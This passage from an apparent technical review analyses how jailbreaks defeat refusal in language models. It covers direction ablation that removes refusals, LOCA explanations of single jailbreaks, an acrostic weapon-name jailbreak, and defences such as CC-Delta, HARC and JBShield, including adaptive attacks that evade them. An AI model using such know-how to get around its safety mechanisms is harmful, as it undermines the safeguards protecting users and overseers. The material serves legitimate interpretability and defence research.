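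The basic splitting score does not distinguish effects that differ only in size from effects that differ in sign. Effects of 0.20 and 0.60 have the same gap as effects of −0.20 and 0.20, so with equal group sizes both splits score 8.0. The researcher has to check the signs afterwards. A significant difference between the groups is not enough to show that the effect is negative in one of them, because that group's own estimate must be clearly below zero.

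As with single prompts, the choice of scale alone may explain a difference in effect size between groups, but a uniform shift in log-odds cannot explain effects of opposite sign.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Comparing groups takes far more data than estimating an overall effect. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the individual effects and $n$ the number of prompts. The standard error of the average effect is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the researcher divides the prompts into two equal groups and $\sigma$ is the same in each, the standard error of the difference between their effects is

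$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference between groups as large as the overall effect takes four times as many prompts. If the difference is only half as large as the overall effect, it takes 16 times as many.

With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points for the overall effect and 10 points for the difference in effect between two equal-sized attack families. A test that easily detects an average effect of 20 points could therefore miss a 20-point difference between the families. The standard error of the difference is larger when the groups are unequal. If one group contains 10% of the prompts, it is 3.3 times that of the overall effect, and estimating the difference as precisely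 as the overall effect takes about 11 times as many prompts.

### False subgroups in two stroke trials

Even tens of thousands of observations may not be enough. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They fitted each method to two thirds of a trial's patients and checked its predictions on the remaining third.

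The predictions looked convincing on the patients used for fitting. In the first trial, those whom a simple regression model expected aspirin to harm did worse with it, and those whom it expected aspirin to help did better. Neither pattern appeared in the remaining patients. One of Chen and colleagues' measures scores how well a method ranks patients by benefit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method based on random forests scored 0.97 on the patients used for fitting but 0.49 on the others, where all 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Models fitted to one trial also failed when applied to the other.

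Aspirin may have had much the same effect on everybody, or its effect may have depended on something the trials did not record. In either case, the methods should have found little variation, but their estimates for individual patients varied widely. Accurate predictions of who would die or need care did not help, because a model can predict outcomes well without correctly estimating who benefits from the drug. In simulated data where the treatment effect varied between patients, some simpler models recovered the effects when their form matched the simulation, while causal forests did poorly.

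A tree fitted to a few hundred jailbreaks could easily produce equally convincing groups. Paired runs remove one large source of noise, but a search can still find chance patterns among the prompts tested.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Research on refusal has mostly relied on groups of prompts chosen in advance. Joad and colleagues, for example, compared 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. They computed a direction for each category from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

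In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and an over-refusal benchmark, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities of 0.96 or more, so sampling noise alone does not explain the differences between categories.

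Steering along the different directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. Whichever direction the researchers added, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. But rates this close to 100% leave almost no room for differences, and the researchers acknowledge that the near-identical results come from using a high steering strength. At less than a third of that strength, Gemma still refused 91% to 99% of harmful requests, but it refused between 38% and 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. There were also exceptions at the main strength, such as the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left the refusal rate for harmful requests at 50%, the same as without steering.

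The choice of direction also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. When the researchers steered it along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all 25 classified responses cited its limits as an AI. With the direction from general safety requests, all 25 cited harm or ethics. Prompts can therefore seem to respond alike when the outcome is recorded only as "refuses" or "answers", yet differ in other ways.

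### What averaging across categories did

Ablation gave a much less uniform picture. The main text compares single-category directions with one that it describes as an equal mixture of all 11 categories:

| Direction ablated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (range) | 0–14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.9–73.5% |
| Described as a mixture of all 11 | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

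The percentages are the share of refusals that ablation ended, on a test set drawn from all the categories. The second row is the source of the 69.5% to 87.1% range given earlier for a mixture of all 11 kinds, but its description does not match the detailed results in Appendix J. There, the Gemma and Llama figures belong to a filtered recipe that keeps only short questions with clear-cut refusals, and they are the best of five attempts. The Qwen figure belongs to a direction built from a single dataset, WildGuardMix. The equal mixture did much worse:

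| Direction ablated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (average of 11) | 2.2% | 23.0% | 21.4% |
| Equal mixture, 3 requests per category | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Equal mixture, 5 requests per category | 43.3% | 29.6% | 27.0% |
| Filtered recipe | 78.9% | 65.5% | 51.4% |
| Curated requests from WildGuardMix | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |

The figures for the mixtures and the filtered recipe are averages over five random samples. The appendix gives different results for the over-refusal direction, which raise the top of the single-category range to 39.8% for Llama and 91.8% for Qwen. The Llama figures may all be somewhat high, because the appendix describes the test set as requests that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them even without ablation.

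Averaging over more categories improved the intervention. In every model, the equal mixture with three requests per category ended more refusals than the single-category directions did on average, and in Gemma it beat all 11 of them. The mixtures also shared a set of harmless requests that the single-category directions did not use, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth. Breadth cannot fully explain the results, because the curated requests came from one dataset and still did better than the equal mixtures in all three models. The single-category direction for general safety came from the same dataset as the curated requests but ended only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. The choice of requests within a dataset mattered at least as much as the number of categories covered.

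### A shared core, separate parts, or both

A simple model shows how averaging over more categories could help. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and all these parts have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range in Gemma. Ablating one category's direction removes half of the shared part. In an average over 11 categories, the separate parts mostly average out, so ablating the average removes 92% of the shared part.

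This is the reverse of the fraud and weapons example, where the two groups had nothing in common and averaging blurred them together. Whether averaging helps or hurts therefore depends on how much the groups share. However, the simple model does not explain why the curated requests do so well.

In Gemma, most of the single-category directions probably failed even on their own category. The test set had equal numbers of prompts from all 11 categories, so ablating a direction that controlled refusal only in its own category would end about 9% of refusals. Ten of the 11 directions ended 4% or less. These weak results are better evidence of how well the directions captured refusal than of whether each category has its own mechanism. Cosine similarity didn't predict the directions' effects well either. The hate speech and crime directions were the most similar pair, but in Gemma ablating the hate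 speech direction ended 0.4% of refusals, while ablating the crime direction ended 14.1%.

To find out which prompts respond alike, a researcher has to apply the same intervention to all of them. Joad and colleagues did this in a separate test, ablating one safety direction and measuring refusal in each category. Before the ablation, Gemma refused all 47 requests tested in each category. Afterward, it refused none of the requests about hate speech or crime, but still refused 34% to 45% in the four categories where requests were unclear or beyond its abilities. Because every category started at 100% refusal, these differences show how much the ablation affected each one. This is better evidence of separate parts, although the ablation ended more than half of the refusals even in those four categories.

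Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for what is specific to each type of harm. They computed harm directions for 11 categories in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with matching topics and wording. They then removed the part of each direction that lay along a general harm direction and added what remained while the model processed harmless instructions.

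For some categories, this remainder was enough to make the model judge a harmless instruction as potentially harmful. The effect was largest for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence, and the ranking of categories was similar in all three models (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). The effect on refusal varied more between models. In Qwen, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate of harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1% of instructions.

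Park and colleagues also found that adding the remainder in one layer usually increased similarity with the general harm direction in later layers, even though the remainder was at right angles to that direction in the layer where they added it. Distinct signals for different harms can therefore feed into a shared one. Together with the ablation results, this favours a shared core with some separate parts. An attack might then interfere with a category's own signal before it reaches the shared one, or with the shared signal itself.

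### A search for groups of jailbreaks

None of these experiments grouped jailbreaks by how they respond to a defence. A researcher could do this by running a large set of attacks with and without a fixed steering vector, then fitting a tree to the effect on each attack. The set should include failed attacks as well as successful ones, because steering can cause a harmful answer only where the model would otherwise have refused.

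Possible modifiers are the harm category, the attack family, the language, the prompt length, and how close the model was to refusing without steering. The first-token log-odds are a convenient measure of closeness, except for attacks whose answers begin like a refusal. If answers are sampled randomly, closeness should be measured on a different run from the one used to calculate the effect. Otherwise, a prompt that looked far from refusal by chance would also seem to benefit more from steering.

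The tree may well split mostly on how close the model already was to refusing, even if steering shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt, so the researcher could fit a second tree to the change in log-odds. If steering changes the answer more often for some attack families than for others but shifts the log-odds by the same amount, the families may differ only in how close the model was to refusing before steering. If the shift also differs, the model probably processes the families differently, at least in the later layers.

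Some modifiers will be correlated. Role-play prompts are usually long, so a split on length could reflect attack family instead, and which one the tree splits on may be almost arbitrary. To separate length from attack family, the researcher could shorten the role-play prompts or pad the others with irrelevant text, then measure the effects again.

Collections of jailbreaks often contain the same harmful request in many versions. If some versions go into the sample used to build the tree and others into the sample used to estimate effects, the two samples are no longer independent. All versions of a request should go into the same sample, and the standard errors should account for the similarity among versions.

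The number of prompts limits how small the groups can be. Suppose the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference at the 5% level. If the prompts are independent, comparing two equal groups requires about 200 prompts in the estimation sample. Comparing an attack family that makes up 10% of the prompts with the rest requires about 540, and comparing a combination of family and language that makes up 1% requires about 4,900. A study with 1,000 prompts could compare the main attack families but not most combinations.

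Paired runs also let researchers check whether the prompts in a group respond alike, which clinical trials cannot do for patients. If steering stops half of the attacks in a group and does nothing to the rest, the tree has missed whatever separates them. Researchers can also leave whole attack families out of the search and test whether groups based on the other features predict the effects on those families. Kirch and colleagues' probes often lost accuracy on new families, and groups found by a tree could fail in the same way.

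## Explaining one successful jailbreak at a time

Steering works less well on role-play prompts than on suffixes, but this does not explain why one particular role-play prompt succeeded. Kumar and Ahuja designed LOCA, short for "local, causal" explanations, to explain individual jailbreaks. It takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a successful jailbreak of the same request, then searches for a small set of changes to the model's internal activity that makes the model refuse the jailbreak. They study single prompts because different attacks may act on different concepts, and the same attack may work for requests about violence but not hacking.

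### How LOCA chooses each change

LOCA works in one layer at a time. Each candidate change patches the jailbreak at one token, along the direction of one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, using a token of the plain request as the source.

This requires matching the tokens of the two prompts. LOCA pairs the template tokens one to one, but any rule for pairing the other tokens is partly arbitrary.

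The number of candidates is enormous. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, the prompt has over 600 tokens and the SAE has over 125,000 features, which gives tens of millions of possible changes. LOCA therefore estimates the effect of each change instead of trying it. Its objective $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on the plain request and on the jailbreak. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The estimated effect of patching feature $k$ at token $i$ is

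$$s(i,k) = \big(v_k^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}\big)\,\big(v_k^{\mathsf T}(x^{\text{plain}}_{m(i)} - x_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, including any changes already made, and $x^{\text{plain}}_{m(i)}$ is the plain request's activation at the matching token $m(i)$. The vector $v_k$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, and $\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the divergence with respect to $x_i$. The first factor is the slope of the divergence along the feature's direction, and the second is the distance the patch would move the activation. If the slope is −2 and the distance is 1.5, the estimated change in the divergence is −3.

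LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated fall, runs the model again, recomputes all the scores, and repeats until the model refuses. If it picks several features at the same token, it patches the whole subspace they span, so that overlapping directions do not count twice.

The estimate assumes a constant slope, which is only roughly true. Across 28,000 changes in a Llama model, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest in layer 3, the earliest layer tested, where the path to the output is longest.

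### Results on four models

Kumar and Ahuja used Kirch and colleagues' dataset of 35 attack methods and set aside 20% of it for testing. For each model, they kept the pairs in which the HarmBench classifier judged that the plain request had failed and the jailbreak had succeeded. They allowed up to 20 changes per jailbreak and counted refusal as restored when the model's first output token matched the one it gave to the plain request.

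| Model | Suitable test pairs | Average changes needed | Layers where refusal returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 225 | 6 to 8 | early, on every jailbreak by layer 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 | 9 | from layer 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 334 | 12 | mostly by layer 10 |
| Qwen | 222 | 10 | by layer 22 |

The average of six changes in Kumar and Ahuja's abstract is therefore the low end of the range for Llama. A jailbreak that LOCA could not fix counts as needing 20 changes, so the averages are too low for any layer where LOCA sometimes failed. Even so, these are small interventions compared with steering every token of a prompt.

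The sample sizes in the paper are mostly consistent. The 1,018 Llama pairs and 1,504 Gemma 2 pairs mentioned earlier combine training and test data. Two ninths of each total should be test data, which gives 226 and 334 pairs, almost exactly the numbers in the table. For Gemma 3, the researchers tested only 140 of the 438 pairs to save computation. But the caption to the main results gives 50 jailbreaks, which is also the size of a random Llama subset in a separate experiment. The discrepancy matters most for the claim that refusal returned on every Llama jailbreak. The true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3% if there were no failures among 225 jailbreaks, or 6% if there were none among 50.

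LOCA tended to choose tokens from the user's prompt in early layers and template tokens in middle layers. This fits the idea that the model first uses the request to determine whether to refuse, then gathers the result at the end of the prompt. In Llama's middle layers, LOCA chose punctuation almost exclusively, but Kumar and Ahuja count all template tokens as punctuation, so this partly repeats the finding about template tokens.

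### What earlier methods averaged away

Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods that also score SAE features but combine the scores across tokens. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for features in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B that would most increase activity along the refusal direction in layer 15. They studied three harmless prompts close to the border of refusal. When the prompt asked about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, strengthening an "infectious disease" feature made the model refuse and warn about a dangerous pathogen. They summed each feature's gradient over all prompt tokens and acknowledged that this could hide what happens at individual tokens.

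In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found a separate set of 20 features for each harmful prompt, but averaged each feature's estimated effect over the tokens. They chose one set per prompt because features tied to particular input tokens cannot be used to intervene on the answer as the model writes it.

Averaging across tokens can hide a useful change. Suppose the slope along a feature is −2 at one token and +2 at another. The average is zero, so the feature appears useless, even though patching it at only the first token could restore refusal.

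The adapted versions of both methods often failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. This is good evidence that the methods are poor at explaining jailbreaks with a few single-token changes, but their designers intended them for other uses. Yeo and colleagues also found it important to consider only features that point close to the refusal direction, a step that Kumar and Ahuja do not mention in their adaptation.

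A better test of LOCA's design is an ablation study on Gemma 2 in which every version used the same objective. One version averaged the gradient over tokens and ranked the changes once. Another scored each token separately but still ranked the changes once. The full method did better than both on every measure.

Recomputing the scores helps when changes overlap. Suppose two changes would each lower the divergence by 3 but do the same job, while a third would lower it by 2 independently. A method that ranks the changes once makes the two overlapping ones first and lowers the divergence by only 3. LOCA recomputes after the first change, finds that its duplicate would now have no effect, and picks the independent one instead, for a total of 5. Recomputing takes longer, so LOCA needs about seven seconds per jailbreak, compared with two for the other methods. The study did not test recomputing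 with averaged gradients, so its results don't show how much recomputing would help without token-specific scores.

### One jailbreak in two layers

Kumar and Ahuja describe one explanation in detail, for a jailbreak that worked on Llama. They ran LOCA separately in layers 11 and 3:

| Layer | Position | Text on which the feature is most active | Change in strength | Divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
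| 11 | template | the start of a reply to a harmful request | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | punctuation in the prompt | requests to write code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | word in the prompt | no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | template | newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | punctuation in the prompt | chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | other punctuation | chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
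| 3 | template | generally harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

In both layers, refusal returned after the last change listed. The explanation from layer 11 is easy to understand. Compared with the plain request, the jailbreak had weakened a feature related to harm and strengthened one related to coding, a harmless task. The first change fits the common account that jailbreaks suppress refusal, but restoring the harm feature did not bring refusal back, so that account is at least incomplete for this prompt. LOCA did not test lowering the coding feature alone. If that would have restored refusal, the harm feature may not have been necessary to the explanation.

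The explanation from layer 3 is much less clear. None of its features relates to harm, and the last change strengthens a feature for harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misunderstood that feature. They interpret the first change as evidence that the model treated one of the attack's instructions as harmless, but this is speculative because the feature has no clear pattern.

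The two explanations do agree on location, since one template token and one punctuation mark appear in both. The explanations could describe the same process at different stages, because layer 3 may come before the model has recognised the request as harmful. Making the layer 3 changes and recording the activations at layer 11 would test this. If the explanations describe the same process, the harm feature should become stronger and the coding feature weaker.

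### Whether the explanation is unique

LOCA makes the best available change at each step, so the set of changes it finds may not be the smallest or the only one that restores refusal. If an attack lowers two signals slightly and restoring either would bring back refusal, LOCA will report only the one that scores better, and a reader won't know that the other would also work.

Research on other behaviours suggests that this could be common. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, in an exhaustive search of small networks, several different circuits could perfectly reproduce the same behaviour. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The models answered two-step questions, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Simba's enemy,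 Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only for the main character. This usually moved the answer from "Scar" towards "Simba".

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it also holds for refusal, jailbreaks that barely succeed may have many equally good explanations.

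Refusal also has some redundancy. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma and Llama models for small sets of SAE features whose removal ended a refusal (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*). Some of the features they found were inactive on the prompt until others were removed. A list of the features active during a refusal would therefore leave out some that could maintain it.

An explanation can also change with the researcher's settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in the search for circuits, such as how to ablate a component and how to measure success. All the options came from published software, and every search used the same model, GPT-2 small, and the same task, completing a sentence with the right name. Each circuit yielded a short statement of its size and most important layers. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of settings. In the most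 common statement, the early layers mattered most, and in the next most common, the late layers did. Holding circuit size fixed and comparing only the layers reduced the disagreement to 27%. These circuits describe average behaviour on one task, so the figures do not transfer directly to LOCA, but LOCA also depends on choices about the layer, the SAE, the matching rule and the objective.

### What restoring refusal leaves open

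Steering can restore refusal by overpowering an attack that acted elsewhere in the model. LOCA avoids this because it resets each chosen feature to a value that occurs on the plain request.

This argument is weaker for tokens inside the request, because the reset value depends on the matching rule. Kumar and Ahuja found that matching these tokens at random worked about as well as their other rules. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry a similar safety signal. If so, the patch may insert a general sign of harm at a convenient position, whether or not the attack removed anything there.

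A patch along one direction can also act through a route the model does not normally use, as in the counterexample from Lamsiyah and colleagues. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) suggests removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation and patching along what remains. If the effect stays about the same, the model is more likely to use that route normally. Another check is to patch the whole activation at the same position. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case where patching one misleading direction reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP output changed it by 8%. For jailbreaks, a failed whole-activation patch would be harder to interpret, because replacing the whole activation at a token could also destroy information the model needs to understand the prompt.

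LOCA explains the difference between two particular prompts, so rewording the plain request could also alter which changes it identifies. Like Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors, the comparison includes changes unrelated to the attack's success. A slightly altered version of the jailbreak that the model refuses would be a more informative reference, but finding one takes extra work. Even plain rewordings do not always produce a refusal. When Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o turn successful jailbreaks back into openly harmful requests, Gemma and Llama refused only 38% and 42% of the rewritten requests.

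Using the first output token to represent refusal also causes a problem when the refusal and the harmful answer begin with the same word, as they do in about 10% of the Llama pairs. LOCA then has almost nothing to change, and the test counts refusal as restored even if the harmful answer follows. If such pairs made up 10% of the sample and needed no changes, an overall average of six changes would mean an average of about 6.7 for the other pairs.

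Kumar and Ahuja also used the HarmBench classifier to judge full answers to 50 jailbreaks on Llama. LOCA did better than both earlier methods in every layer. But they made all 20 changes before generating these answers, so the result does not show that the first six or so are enough to prevent a harmful answer.

The feature labels are another source of error. Kumar and Ahuja found interpretation slow and unreliable in Llama's early layers, and harder still in Gemma 2, whose SAEs were trained on general text instead of chats. Prakash and colleagues asked people to label each feature with the types of harm it represented, but these labels rarely matched the types of prompt that activated the feature. Prakash and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A LOCA explanation might therefore use different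 concepts if the researcher retrained the SAE.

### Checks for a single explanation

Researchers could test some of these doubts with little compute. A set of six changes has only 64 subsets, and a set of nine has 512, so they could try every subset to find out which changes are necessary. Excluding the chosen features and running LOCA again would show whether a completely different set also works. Reversing the direction of the patches would test whether giving the plain request the jailbreak's values for these features can stop the model from refusing it.

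A common control is to make random changes of the same size, but this is easy to pass because most random changes do very little. Yavuz uses questions about capital cities to show why this control is not enough. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other cities also had almost no effect. The model needed those neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

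The equivalent test for LOCA would take the replacement values from other prompts. If values from a refused request on an unrelated topic work just as well, the explanation is about refusal in general, not this request. If values from a harmless request also work, the changes probably have little to do with harm.

To test whether an explanation depends on incidental wording, the researcher could paraphrase the jailbreak, confirm that it still succeeds, and patch the same features at the corresponding tokens. In Yavuz's experiments, groups of neurons chosen for one question also worked on rewordings of it but had much weaker effects on other questions. An explanation that fails on a close paraphrase may still be correct for the original prompt, but it would not help much in predicting what similar attacks will do.

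It would also help to measure how much of each LOCA patch lies along the averaged refusal direction. One case study cannot show how often individual explanations depart from the common account. Yeo and colleagues found evidence for that account in other attacks, which reword requests to seem harmless. When these attacks succeeded, refusal-related features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than on openly harmful versions of the same requests. When the attacks failed, the features were only 18% and 10% less active. More than 60% of the features that Yeo and colleagues had identified as common to refusals of different harms also appeared in the sets for individual prompts. Individual explanations may therefore have much in common.

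### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explained a model's responses to single prompts differently. They approximated the MLPs of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a network of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph of how the active features influenced one another and the next token. Because the graph describes an approximation, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

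One example is a jailbreak in which the user hides the name of a weapon in the first letters of other words and asks how to make one. When a user asks the question plainly, features for the weapon and for making it activate features for dangerous requests, which lead to a refusal. With the jailbreak, the model works out the letters separately and never combines them into a representation of the word, so it does not recognise the request as harmful when it chooses its first token.

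Even after the model has written the weapon's name, the two features most relevant to harm or refusal reach only about 30% and 10% of their activity on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet connected the weapon with the request to make something. To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon at that point in the answer, and this could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon alone never made refusal the most likely outcome. However, the successful test set the feature to ten times the strength it naturally reaches later in the answer, so it shares some problems with steering with a large vector.

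An averaged measurement would probably show low refusal activity on this jailbreak, which the common account would call suppression. The graph suggests instead that the model never produced a refusal signal, because it had not recognised the request. Adding activity along the refusal direction might stop both attacks that suppress the signal and attacks like this one, but training the model to recognise concealed words would address only attacks like this one.

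Attribution graphs contain only active features, so they cannot show why a refusal feature stayed inactive. To find that out, Lindsey and colleagues had to compare the jailbreak with the plain request, and LOCA starts from the same comparison. The graphs also treat attention as fixed. In this example, the model gives some harmful information and then starts to refuse at the beginning of a new sentence. When the researchers turned off the features that mark a new sentence, the model refused directly if they held attention fixed, but kept complying if attention could respond. The graph therefore leaves out an important part of the mechanism.

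LOCA's patches can affect attention in later layers, but the method covers only the first output token, so it would miss the later change from compliance to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Kumar and Ahuja restored the opening of a refusal far more often, but restoring it doesn't require understanding the features involved, and they interpret only one of their explanations in detail.

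## Testing defences that act on internal representations

A method like LOCA explains an attack after it has succeeded, whereas a defence must apply a rule fixed in advance to prompts its designers have never seen. In a representation-level defence, the rule usually comes from the model's average activity over a set of example prompts, so it can only work on a new prompt that resembles those examples in the ways the rule depends on.

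### What each kind of defence holds fixed

The simplest detectors measure activity along a fixed direction and flag a prompt when the result crosses a threshold. This works if harmful prompts of every kind fall on the same side of the threshold. Steering towards refusal needs one vector strong enough to stop every attack without making the model refuse harmless requests.

Some defences steer only when a condition is met. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, CAST, against four attack families on Llama-3.1 8B. CAST lowered the attacks' average success rate from 43.0% to 35.5%, but it also raised refusals on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 10.9% to 28.3%.

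Sparse-feature defences choose the vector more carefully. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests on their own with the same requests quoted inside a jailbreak. They measured how the jailbreak changed the strength of each SAE feature at the request's own tokens, and used a statistical test to select features that changed consistently across 2,020 pairs. Their defence, CC-Delta, shifts these features back by the average change. Keeping the SAE's reconstruction error, as described earlier, gives

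$$x' = x + \alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}(m \odot \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ holds the average changes, $m$ is 1 for selected features and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Nothing in the added term depends on the prompt, so CC-Delta is still steering with one fixed vector.

The choice of vector affected how well steering worked on new attacks. Assogba and colleagues calibrated CC-Delta on five attack families and tested it on seven others, six of which reword the request instead of quoting it. In all four models, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better on the new families than steering with an ordinary mean difference did. Its main drawback was that the model followed instructions less well. CC-Delta often needed tens to hundreds of features to defend effectively, whereas LOCA needed an average of 6 to 12 changes to restore refusal on one jailbreak. The two methods intervene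 differently, but one would expect this gap if different jailbreaks require different changes.

HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues propose, changes the model's weights instead. It builds on the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, did the reverse, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, lowered both. HARC fine-tunes the model so that harmful prompts activate both signals. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are cosine similarities with the two averaged directions, training minimises

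$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is zero once both similarities reach the margin $m$. Similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because a model may recognise harm only after it has started writing.

HARC reduced PAIR's success rate on Llama from 47.0% to 6.0%, but CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues argue that CodeAttack activates neither direction, which leaves the training almost no signal to amplify. However, the gradient of a cosine similarity has length $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}/\lVert x\rVert$, so for a given activation length it is largest when the activation is at right angles to the direction. The problem may instead be that the training prompts did not resemble CodeAttack.

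Anthropic has built a system for production use that also reads internal activity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe uses the same weights for every exchange, so it relies on harmful exchanges sharing some signal it can detect. But it does not require knowledge of how an attack works, and it can flag an answer that becomes harmful only partway through.

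### JBShield and its re-examination

JBShield depends heavily on averages, and its good benchmark results can mislead. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built the defence from 30 harmless requests, 30 plain harmful requests and 30 jailbreaks from each attack family. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones at random and took the difference between each pair's last-token activations. The main direction of these differences, $v_t$, represents what they call the toxic concept. Differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests gave a second direction for each attack family, $v_j$, which represents the jailbreak concept.

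For a new prompt with activation $x$, JBShield computes

$$s_t = \cos(x - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(x - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j),$$

where each $\mu$ is an average activation and the two scores can come from different layers. If both scores exceed their thresholds, JBShield flags the prompt, adds a multiple of $v_t$ to the activations and subtracts a multiple of $v_j$. The multiples are differences between average projections. The directions, reference points, thresholds and steering strengths therefore all summarise the same small sets of prompts.

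Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five models and nine attack families, and reported that it reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. But on Mistral 7B, adversarial suffixes still succeeded 36% of the time, and jailbreaks collected from the internet 24%. They also tested attacks designed to get past JBShield. For one type, their text gives an average success rate of 0.4%, but their table lists 18% for Vicuna 7B and zero for the other four models, which averages 3.6%.

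Further tests on Mistral 7B measured how well the detector recognised jailbreak families it had not been calibrated on. It did well on most, but not on Puzzler, which gives the model clues to a harmful request instead of stating it. Accuracy was about 0.75, but the F1 score, which reflects both missed jailbreaks and false alarms, fell below 0.2. With equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, an accuracy of 0.75 would imply an F1 score of at least 0.67. This test must have contained many more harmless prompts than jailbreaks, so accuracy is a poor measure of how many jailbreaks the detector caught.

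Zhang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content in 850 role-play jailbreaks with harmless content. JBShield still detected the toxic concept in 692 of them on Mistral 7B and 686 on Vicuna 13B, but in at most 79 on each of the other three models. On Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, the "toxic" direction evidently responds to the role-play text as well as to harm.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that on Llama 3 8B, attacks fitted to the defence succeeded up to about half of the time. They then built a new detector that looks for unusual patterns of activity, and needs no examples of jailbreaks. It computes a refusal direction in each of three layers and measures the prompt's cosine similarity with it at the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, $f$. From 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful requests, Derya and Sunar calculated each group's mean $\mu$ and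 covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The detector measures the distance to each group as

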